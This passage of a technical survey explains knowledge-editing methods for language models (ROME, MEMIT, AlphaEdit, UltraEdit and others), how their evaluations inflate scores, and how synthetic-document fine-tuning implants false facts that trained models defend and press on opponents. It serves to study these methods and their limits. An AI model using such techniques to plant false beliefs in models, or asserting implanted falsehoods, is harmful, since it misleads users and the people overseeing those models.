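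Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal runs and 8.5% in the noisy ones. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs alone recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs alone recovered only 1.6. The team concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

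The paper's appendix gives some reasons for doubt. The 6.6 points came from restoring about ten neighboring feed-forward layers at once, and restoring just one had a negligible effect. The last token of the name is also not always the important one. For example, the model's answer about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depended on "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

As further evidence, the team found that edits worked best at the location that tracing had identified, the last subject token in the middle layers. But a successful edit at one layer shows only that this layer can override the old answer, which may have come from somewhere else. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported "surprising differences" between tracing and editing results. A survey by Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, still calls the reliability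 of causal localization uncertain. In practice, editors use a preset layer for each model, such as layer 6 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, based on averages over many facts, instead of tracing each fact.

### The ROME update

Meng's team called their editing method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It needs a key and a value for the new fact. For the key, the editor runs the subject's name through the model after random openings and averages the keys that the chosen layer produces. For the value, the editor searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Andy Burnham" when the vector replaces the layer's output at "Kingdom". The key identifies only the subject, so the new value also has to preserve whatever else the layer supplies about the country. The search therefore penalizes changes in how the model completes "United Kingdom is a".

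No weights have changed so far. To insert the new pair, let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys already in use and those of $V_0$ their values. Meng's team assumes that the existing matrix $W$ fits these pairs as well as any matrix could, in the sense of minimizing the squared error $\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2$. At the minimum, the derivative is zero, which gives

$$W K_0 K_0^\top = V_0 K_0^\top$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while meeting one exact condition, $W'k = v$. The standard technique for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, adds a vector of unknowns $\Lambda$:

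$$W' K_0 K_0^\top = V_0 K_0^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $K_0 K_0^\top$ leaves

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The condition $W'k = v$ then determines $\Lambda$, and the full update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

$W$ and $W'$ are the second matrix of the chosen feed-forward layer before and after the edit. $k$ is the subject's key, and $v$ is the desired value. The layer currently returns $Wk$ for this key, so the correction needed is $v - Wk$. $C$ describes how strongly existing keys use each direction, and the editor estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited layer returns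 exactly $v$ for $k$.

The change to the weights is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this regularity can help reveal which layer someone edited.

A two-dimensional example shows how edits interfere. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. The correction $v - Wk$ is $(-1, 1)$, and the denominator is 1:

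$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now returns $(0, 1)$, as intended. The key $(0, 1)$, at right angles to it, still returns $(0, 1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with the edited one. It used to return $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now returns $(0, 1.4)$, although nobody asked for its value to change. In general, another key $q$ receives this share of the correction:

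$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

$C$ shifts interference from directions that existing keys use heavily to directions they use less. For example, if the edited key is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $C$ is the identity, the key $(0, 1)$ receives 80% of the correction and $(1, 0)$ receives 60%. If existing keys use the second direction more, so that $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, the share for $(0, 1)$ drops to 38% and the share for $(1, 0)$ rises to 115%.

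ROME works well for single edits. Meng's team used it to write 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, starting from the original model each time. The new answer became more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered this to 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as working in medicine.

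These scores count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it wouldn't write the new answer. When Ren's team had models write out full answers, single edits scored well below the near-perfect results in earlier papers. Like the fine-tuning described earlier, ROME changes a fact in only one direction, so the reverse of the fact needs a separate edit.

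### From one edit to thousands

Meng's team presented ROME as a research tool for editing one fact at a time, then developed MEMIT to edit many. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes how MEMIT first calculates, for each fact, the change needed in the hidden state at the last of several chosen layers. It then edits these layers in order, with each supplying a roughly equal part of that change. After each layer, it recalculates what remains, because editing one layer alters the input to all the layers above. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J, where 10,000 edits took about nine hours.

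Within each layer, MEMIT solves for all the new facts together. If $K_1$ contains their keys and $V_1$ the values wanted from this layer, the change, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it with slightly different symbols, is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

ROME requires the edited key to return the new value, while MEMIT balances the new value against the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT's formula makes the edited key return $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. The overlapping key returns $(0.3, 1.1)$, which is closer to its original value than what it returns under ROME.

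That difference may help explain the effects of applying the methods repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited one fact after another in GPT-J. Every ROME edit succeeded until the model broke down. Some MEMIT edits failed along the way, but the model declined for much longer before it broke down. With both methods, edits increasingly changed answers about neighboring facts.

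AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to rule out such damage. The editor collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes $K_0K_0^\top$ and breaks it down into perpendicular directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) that shows how heavily the keys use it. It keeps only the directions with a number below 0.01. If these are the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, then

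$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top, \qquad PK_0 \approx 0, \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

Multiplying a change by $P$ removes any part of it that would affect the protected keys. With that settled, the editor looks for the change that best fits the new facts, with penalties for its size and for disturbing earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$:

$$\min_\Delta \; \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

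In the small example, suppose the editor protects $(0.6, 0.8)$ and, to keep the arithmetic simple, ignores the penalties. The edited matrix then has rows $(0, 0.75)$ and $(1, 0.25)$. The edited key returns $(0, 1)$ as before, and the protected key still returns $(0.6, 0.8)$. But the key $(0, 1)$, which the plain ROME edit left alone, now returns $(0.75, 0.25)$. Protecting that key too would leave no direction for any edit. Real layers have far more directions available, but still a finite number, and an edit may still change facts outside the protected sample.

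After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit made the new answer the more probable one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same result for AlphaEdit. They found that performance stayed steady through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general skills and made them less likely to refuse unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute partly to differences in how those models are built.

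### Learned editors and UltraEdit

Another family of methods trains a second, smaller network, called a hypernetwork, to do the editing. The hypernetwork takes the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training would move each weight, and outputs a modified weight change. It is trained to produce changes that teach the new fact and leave unrelated answers the same.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, point out a weakness in this design. The hypernetwork learns from the original model, but every edit changes that model, so its outputs fit less and less well. Earlier versions failed after roughly 100 edits. The team's own method, RLEdit, trains the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits, using reinforcement learning. After the edit at step $t$, the hypernetwork receives the reward

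$$r_t = -\left(L_{\text{base}} + L_{\text{back}} + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\right)$$

$L_{\text{base}}$ measures errors on the new fact and changes to unrelated answers. $L_{\text{back}}$ does the same for the last few facts in the sequence, counting older ones less. The third term, with strength $\eta$, discourages large weight changes. Training maximizes the total reward over the sequence, so the hypernetwork is trained on models it has already altered. RLEdit still performed satisfactorily after 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each.

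UltraEdit, by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, needs no second network. For each fact, it takes the hidden state where the answer belongs and the gradient at the same place. It rescales both using a running average and spread over all edits so far. It then turns each rescaled gradient into a target change and finds the weight change that best produces all the targets in a batch, usually of 100 facts:

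$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1}H^\top U$$

The rows of $H$ are the hidden states, the rows of $U$ are the target changes, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the solution small. The running statistics were essential. On 20,000 edits, accuracy averaged 84.5% across three models, but it fell to 36.2% without the rescaling and to 1.1% when Gu's team froze the statistics at an early stage. Hidden states and gradients drift as edits accumulate, so a scale that suited the original model soon becomes unsuitable.

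The team also applied two million edits to Llama 3, which afterward answered 83.5% of the edited questions correctly and 79.1% of their rewordings. After 20,000 edits, the model's scores on four general benchmarks had barely changed. The team didn't test general ability after two million edits, so it's unclear how that many affected it.

### Edits stored outside the original weights

Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and put new facts in an added component. GRACE stores corrective internal values in a codebook and substitutes them when the model receives an input similar to a previously corrected one. WISE trains separate copies of some weights and switches to them when a question seems to concern an edited fact.

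In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, Kim (2026) stores facts as readable records. The underlying model combines a network of 103 million parameters with large tables of text statistics. Writing new facts into the tables failed because the last few words before an answer are usually the same from one question to the next. Kim therefore added an external edit layer. Each record holds the subject's name, the answer and a key, which is the hidden state at the point where the answer should begin.

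A record takes effect only if the exact name appears in the last 64 tokens and the current hidden state closely matches the key (a cosine similarity of at least 0.93). The layer then raises the score of the answer's next token to 1.5 above the highest score, which makes that token about 4.5 times as likely as its nearest rival at a temperature of 1. After 10,000 edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their rewordings correctly, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. With fine-tuning or LoRA, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the edits and its language was badly damaged, though a network this small may be unusually easy to damage.

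Whether such methods change internal knowledge depends on what counts as the model. They differ from ordinary retrieval because they don't put text into the prompt. But Kim's records are plain data that anyone with access can read or delete, and deleting one removes the fact without changing any weights. The model can also use a fact only when the question contains the name it is filed under, so a record filed under "United Kingdom" can't help with "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" By the definition used here, Kim's layer and GRACE change the system's answers but not its internal knowledge. WISE is harder to classify, since training writes the new facts into weights, but only into copies that the model uses for some questions. It seems fair to say that the whole system has learned something but the original model hasn't.

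### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Most early tests of editing used a few thousand facts, many of them deliberately false. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a larger and more realistic test called WikiBigEdit. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, kept the facts that were new or changed, and used a language model to turn them into 506,035 questions, grouped into eight time steps. Before any updating, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered an average of 82% of the questions incorrectly.

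Further questions test whether an update carries over. Some reword the original question or put it in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Others ask about a similar fact that should stay the same. Multi-hop questions require two updates at once. For example, to name the company that makes the product podcasts are named after, a model must know that the word "podcast" comes from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. Some updates concern old facts, such as the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, so the benchmark measures the ability to add missing facts as well as to replace outdated ones.

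ROME and MEMIT broke the models within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided a breakdown, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to the level of the unedited model. Fine-tuning with small LoRA adapters did better than the editing methods at first, then declined as the updates accumulated. Blending each new adapter into the previous weights at a strength of 25% gave steadier results over all eight time steps and overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates.

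Retrieval beat everything else but took up to twice as long per answer. It was nearly perfect on the original questions because the system had stored those questions with their answers. It also scored 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on questions in a character's voice. On multi-hop questions, it barely improved on the unedited models. It found both of the facts it needed only 10% of the time, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

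The study came out before RLEdit and UltraEdit had been tested on its questions. Gu's team later ran several editors on about 17,000 of them with Llama 3. UltraEdit answered 79.6% correctly, RLEdit 75.4%, AlphaEdit 63.2% and WISE 34.1%. After 500,000 edits, UltraEdit still scored 69.0%. The early collapse is therefore specific to certain methods. But UltraEdit answered only 35.6% of the multi-hop questions correctly after 17,000 edits, so much of what it had added was of little use for reasoning.

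### How local edits spread

Ren and colleagues offer a general explanation for the damage. They collected a layer's hidden states for many inputs and measured how much these vary in each direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the variation is extremely uneven, a condition they call dimensional collapse. At layer 20, it is about 75 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest. An edit that moves the hidden state by a distance $|c_j|$ in direction $j$ then has a relative effect of

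$$R_j = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$ is the usual variation in that direction. When $\sigma_j$ is tiny, even a small edit can swamp the normal signal. If successive edits push the same way, the effect grows in proportion to their number. Later layers receive the distorted hidden states as input, so a change in one place can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with the edited fact.

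The formula is sound, but it doesn't establish whether the weak directions matter. A direction that hardly varies may carry almost no useful information, in which case a large relative change there would do little harm. In the team's tests of ROME and MEMIT, larger distortions went with worse performance on most of the four standards, but AlphaEdit showed no significant relationship. The paper presents the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

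Its experiments give a more direct measure of the harm. These are the results of sequential editing on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, which works through problems in writing before it answers:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
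| WISE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| GRACE | 38.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

The baseline for the locality column is the unedited model's 15.5%, so AlphaEdit lost about half of the correct answers to unrelated questions. GRACE lost none, but its edits almost never worked when the wording changed.

With ROME, average accuracy on mathematics problems also fell, by only 2.7 points after 10 edits but almost to zero after 100. AlphaEdit caused almost no loss at 100 edits, which conflicts with the paper's broad conclusion that editing consistently damages core abilities. UltraEdit's stable benchmark scores after 20,000 edits also conflict with it, but those benchmarks involve classification and multiple choice. Long chains of reasoning may be more fragile, because one error can spoil everything after it, and Ren's team didn't test UltraEdit on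 them.

Edits can also leave a model contradicting itself. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters and asked about facts at different levels of a hierarchy, from broad concepts to specific details. Edits often altered related facts that should have stayed the same. They also often made a model more likely to support two incompatible statements about those related facts in different contexts. Facts about history were harder to change than facts about biology, economics or physics. However, many of the accuracy scores are near 25%, the score expected from random guessing on the study's four-choice questions, so small differences between models or subjects mean little.

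Edits can also fail when a model reasons before answering. Ren's team found that some edits changed the next token, but the model went back to the outdated fact as it reasoned. In other cases, the model invented a plausible explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one. A model edited to change the prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham could thus name Burnham in a one-line answer and Starmer after a page of reasoning.

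## Whether a changed model has learned the fact or only repeats it

A model whose answer depends on how long it reasons has new weights, but it's a stretch to say that it knows who governs Britain. To tell learning from repetition, researchers change a model and then ask it questions that the change did not rehearse. Suppose a developer has edited a model with the sentence "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham". Five kinds of question would help show what the edit achieved:

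| What the new answer should do | Question | If the model learned the fact | If it only repeats the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive rewording | Who heads the British government? | Burnham | Starmer |
| Carry over to implied facts | Is Keir Starmer still in office? | No | Yes |
| Combine with other facts | Which city region did the British prime minister once run as mayor? | Greater Manchester | None, he used to be a prosecutor |
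| Withstand contradiction | Are you sure? I thought it was Starmer. | Yes, it's Burnham | Sorry, it's Starmer |
| Displace the old answer | Who is prime minister now, Starmer or Burnham? | Burnham | Starmer |

Researchers call the consequences of a changed fact its ripple effects. For invented facts, these are often undecided. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, it is unclear whether a year would still last 365 days. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deal with this by writing several paragraphs about the imagined world before they teach it to a model. The problem mostly doesn't arise with real news, because the consequences are already settled.

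A question that combines two facts tests whether the model knows both. A model that never learned about Burnham's years as mayor will fail the third question no matter how good the edit was, so a careful tester first checks whether the model knows about them.

The last two tests also need care. A model should keep its answer when a user only expresses doubt, but change it when shown a news report from 2028 that names a new prime minister. It should also retain the old answer as a fact about the past, and still name Starmer when asked who was prime minister in 2025. A benchmark that only checks whether a new answer has replaced the old one doesn't test this.

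### How teacher forcing inflates scores

Many published success rates come from tests that use teacher forcing. The technique comes from training, where a model always predicts the next token of an existing text. In a test, software feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer in place of the ones it produced itself.

Suppose the correct answer is "Andy Burnham", treated here as two tokens, and the edit has failed. The model begins with "Keir" and, left alone, would continue with "Starmer". Under teacher forcing, the software replaces "Keir" with "Andy", and the model can then easily predict "Burnham". One of the two tokens is right, so a test that marks each token separately scores this failed edit at 50%.

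The inflation depends on that partial credit. If a test required every token to be right, and the model always picked its top-scoring token, supplying the correct tokens would not change the result, because a model that gets each one right would have written the same answer anyway. But teacher forcing also supplies the length of the answer. The software checks two tokens and stops, so a model that would have written "Andy Burnham is a former minister, and the prime minister is Keir Starmer" gets full marks.

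In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested editing methods on questions from widely used question-answering datasets, under conditions closer to ordinary use. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The team found several faults in earlier tests and judged teacher forcing the most serious. When they applied edits one after another, the methods were failing badly by 1,000 edits.

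In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with and without teacher forcing. Before any editing, it scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without. Much of a high score can therefore come from the test itself. After editing with AlphaEdit, the scores were 96.2% and 78.0%. The gap was widest for UltraEdit, which Gu and Huang had helped develop, at 89.9% with teacher forcing and 58.5% without.

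### Making the model choose

Gu's team then tested whether the new answer had displaced the old one. They collected 1,000 questions that the unedited model answered incorrectly. When asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, for example, it said "Aubert" instead of John Russell Hind. After editing in the correct answers, they gave the model the old and new answers as options and told it to choose from its own memory. A second version added "uncertain" as an option. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't pick it from the list.

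| | Writes the new answer, with teacher forcing | Writes it without | Picks it from the options | Picks it after reading a passage for the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Models edited with AlphaEdit did about as well when they had to choose an answer as when they wrote freely. Models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit wrote the new answer most of the time but picked it only slightly more often than the unedited model did. When "uncertain" was an option, they also chose it much more often than before editing.

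Log-probabilities would have suggested otherwise. Gu's team measured how far each edit had moved the odds between the two answers:

$$\log P(\text{new answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{question})$$

For RLEdit, the shift in log-probability averaged 8.17, or odds of about 3,500 to 1 in favor of the new answer. Yet the same model picked the new answer only 41.9% of the time. A large shift shows that the changed weights affect this question, but not that the model will prefer the new answer when the question takes another form.

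AlphaEdit looks worst in the last column of the table, where a passage supporting the old answer cut its score from 79.4% to 5.9%. The unedited model wrote these passages, and the one about the asteroid 14 Irene mistakes it for a radioactive isotope. But passages also changed the unedited model's answers. It picked the new answer 88.5% of the time when given a passage supporting it, up from 33.7%. A passage seems to override knowledge from this model's original training nearly as easily as it overrides an edit. The 5.9% therefore probably reflects how the model treats any text in its prompt, and it is weak evidence that the edit was shallow.

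Gu's team also tested repeated changes to the same facts by editing 1,000 correct answers into a model, replacing them with false ones, and then restoring the correct ones. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the most recently edited answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, the rates were 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8%. Overwriting an edit was harder than making the first one, which is a problem for keeping a model current on facts that change often, such as who holds a given office.

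### Whether multiple choice is a fair test of belief

A model can pass a multiple-choice test without having accepted the new fact. Slocum's team told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it scored well on both multiple-choice and open questions. Its performance dropped when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. AlphaEdit's 79.4% result is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has learned the new facts.

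A model can also fail the test even if its weights hold the new answer. These editors work on questions followed by answers, whereas the test requires choosing between lettered options. If thousands of changes have damaged the model's general abilities, it may handle the options badly regardless of what it has stored. Such damage could explain the rise in "uncertain" choices as well as an incomplete change of knowledge could. The order and wording of the options can also affect the result, so Gu's team repeated the test with different arrangements.

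The unedited model picked the correct answer 33.7% of the time when it saw both that answer and its own, even though the researchers had selected questions on which it wrote something else. A model's written answers and its choices can therefore disagree without any editing. The term "surface compliance" assumes that the written answer is superficial and the choice reveals the model's underlying knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish which is the better guide to that knowledge.

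*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implanted belief took hold is essentially the same problem as checking whether an ordinary model has a belief. The sensible approach is to use several kinds of test and see whether they agree.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried a simple check. One of their edits changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the sentence ends in "is not".

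They applied 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and used four datasets. These are the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3:

| Dataset | Gives the edited answer after "is" | Gives it after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The reverse experiment gave a similar result. After the researchers edited the model with statements of the form "is not English", it completed prompts ending in "is" with the answer the edit had negated. This happened 83.0% of the time with AlphaEdit on Multi-CounterFact.

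One possible reason is that these editors attach the new value to the subject's name, so the edit takes effect when the model processes "Darrieux", before it reaches "is" or "is not". Liu's team argues that such edits create a shortcut from a name to a word and bypass the meaning of the sentence. They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to an input to force a chosen output.

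The paper overstates its results when it concludes that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the methods produced the edited answer after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time with Llama 3. The high figures elsewhere are hard to interpret without knowing how often an unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it often does, part of the problem is how the model handles negation.

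Liu's team also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model edited with AlphaEdit wrote the edited answer 86.0% of the time on Multi-CounterFact but judged the statement true only 31.2% of the time. On ZsRE, the figures were 82.4% and 47.3%. This result is harder to dismiss than the negation result because the question is straightforward. However, a general tendency to answer "false" would produce the same pattern, and only asking the same question about the old statement could rule that out.

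### Comparing an edit with a fact in the prompt

When an edited model fails a question that takes two steps of reasoning, it may lack the fact, or it may be bad at such questions. Putting the fact in the prompt helps show which. If the model then answers correctly, it can do the reasoning, and the problem is the edit.

*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve editing methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning, a form of retrieval that adds a stored fact to the prompt only when it is relevant to the question. The models wrote their answers without teacher forcing. The test of portability covered other names for the same subject, conclusions that follow from the changed fact, and the fact in reverse.

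Selective Contextual Reasoning performed best in every setting. Most of the methods that modify weights carried over poorly to related questions, and models edited with them largely lost the ability to reason through several steps. The later tests by Ren's team, described above, also showed a wide gap in portability. The models could evidently do a fair amount of reasoning with a fact in their context, but editing the fact into their weights did not make it available in the same way.

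This advantage depends on finding the right text, which Thede's retrieval system rarely did for questions that needed two updated facts.

### Recovering the old answer

An edit adds a change to the existing values in a weight matrix, so anyone who knew the exact change made by ROME could subtract it and get the original model back. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of whether someone can undo an edit without knowing what it was.

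They used a mask $K$, which is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix $\hat{W}$. Multiplying the two entry by entry,

$$\hat{W} \odot K$$

keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. For ROME, they trained each mask on 3,000 separate edits. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once and trained the mask on one of the edited layers. Training favored masks that made the original answer more probable than the edited one, with penalties for removing many weights or disturbing the model's other predictions. The team then tried the masks on edits that had played no part in the training, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT.

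The study tested ROME and MEMIT on three models, with a separate mask for each of the six combinations. In five combinations, removing 4.5% to 10% of the weights in an edited layer made the original answer more probable again for 70% to 82% of the unseen edits. In the sixth, ROME on Qwen2.5, the mask had to remove 15.3% of the weights and reversed 68% of the edits.

Holmov's team also traced how the edits work in two of the models. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which draws attention in later layers away from the original information. The later feed-forward layers still process the fact much as they did before the edit. The mask removes the excess attention. When the researchers applied it before making new edits with ROME, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them, which would explain why facts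 that depend on the old ones don't change. For instance, if a model keeps its original knowledge about Paris, an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France has little effect on everything else the model associates with the capital.

The experiment gives good evidence that the old answer remains recoverable. The evidence for a general mechanism is a bit weaker, because the unseen facts covered the same ten relation types as the training facts. An edit counted as reversed if the old answer merely became more probable than the new one. The model's top prediction matched the original less often in most settings, in 60% to 78% of cases. The study did not cover AlphaEdit or fine-tuning.

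When an edit reflects a real change of prime minister, a trace of the old answer isn't necessarily a fault, because the model should still retain the fact that Starmer held the office. But simply replacing his name with his successor's doesn't mark him as a *former* prime minister, so his name can return as the current answer when the model reasons at length.

### Training on synthetic documents

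The strongest evidence that changing a model's weights can teach it a fact, rather than only make it repeat the fact, comes from a slower and more expensive method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat the fact as true, and the developer trains the target model on them.

Slocum's team started with a description of a world in which the fact is true. A model used this description to list types of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and to come up with ideas for individual documents. It then wrote and revised the documents, producing 40,000 of about 500 tokens each for every fact. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the trained model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. They then used the mixture to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with a LoRA adapter.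 Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact. At that price, covering each of WikiBigEdit's half a million questions separately would cost about $40 million, although one set of documents could serve many related facts.

They taught 24 false facts this way, one per copy of the model. They compared the results with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 system prompts written to convince the model of the fact. One of the facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when 350 °F is standard. The tests went well beyond repeating the number:

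- writing software for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe
- answering questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries
- estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last
- answering under the instruction that its recent training contained something false and that it should reason from first principles
- finding the error in a text that assumes the false fact
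- defending the fact over four turns against another model that points out contradictions

Synthetic documents and prompting both led models to use the facts in practical tasks and indirect reasoning. Under pressure, the prompted models often dropped the fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything. This comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit makes short substitutions, so the team had to break each story into many single-sentence edits. But adding more rewordings of those edits brought no consistent improvement.

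The team also taught six false facts to copies of Qwen3-32B and let them reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The extra reasoning had almost no effect on whether the models kept to the false facts. In Ren's tests, by contrast, some edited models returned to the old fact as they reasoned.

Slocum's team held the number of documents constant and varied how diverse they were. More diverse documents greatly improved answers to indirect questions but hardly changed answers to direct ones, so a test with only direct questions would have missed the benefit. O'Neill's experiments with varied examples, described earlier, also suggest that variety helps.

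The method worked poorly for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Training worked better when the original model assigned the false answer a higher probability.

In this study, the weakest support for updating comes from facts about events after the model's training data ends. The researchers took surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events hadn't happened. The untrained model already found many of these versions plausible, so high agreement after training is little evidence that the model learned them. Shenfeld's experiment on the natural disasters of 2025 is better evidence, because the facts were real and specific, and the model used them to answer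 questions that didn't name the disasters.

### Looking inside for signs of disbelief

A model could pass all these tests by answering as if the new facts were true, so Slocum's team also examined its internal numerical values. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these values, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe generally classified the taught version of a fact as true and the original as false. But it gave similar results for facts supplied only in a prompt, so this kind of probe can't show that a fact is in the weights.

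A stricter test used a smaller Llama model taught 20 false and 20 true facts. The researchers trained probes to distinguish false statements, including the implanted ones, from true ones, and tested each probe on a topic it had not seen. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. Even a successful probe may have detected something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

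Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used another technique, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal values partway through its computation into words. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on synthetic documents about one false fact, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translations. These words appeared when a model processed other false facts, but not when it processed the one it had been taught. The training also made the models worse than the original at saying whether things were real or fictional. Training on true facts might do less harm, since they fit better with the rest of what a model knows.

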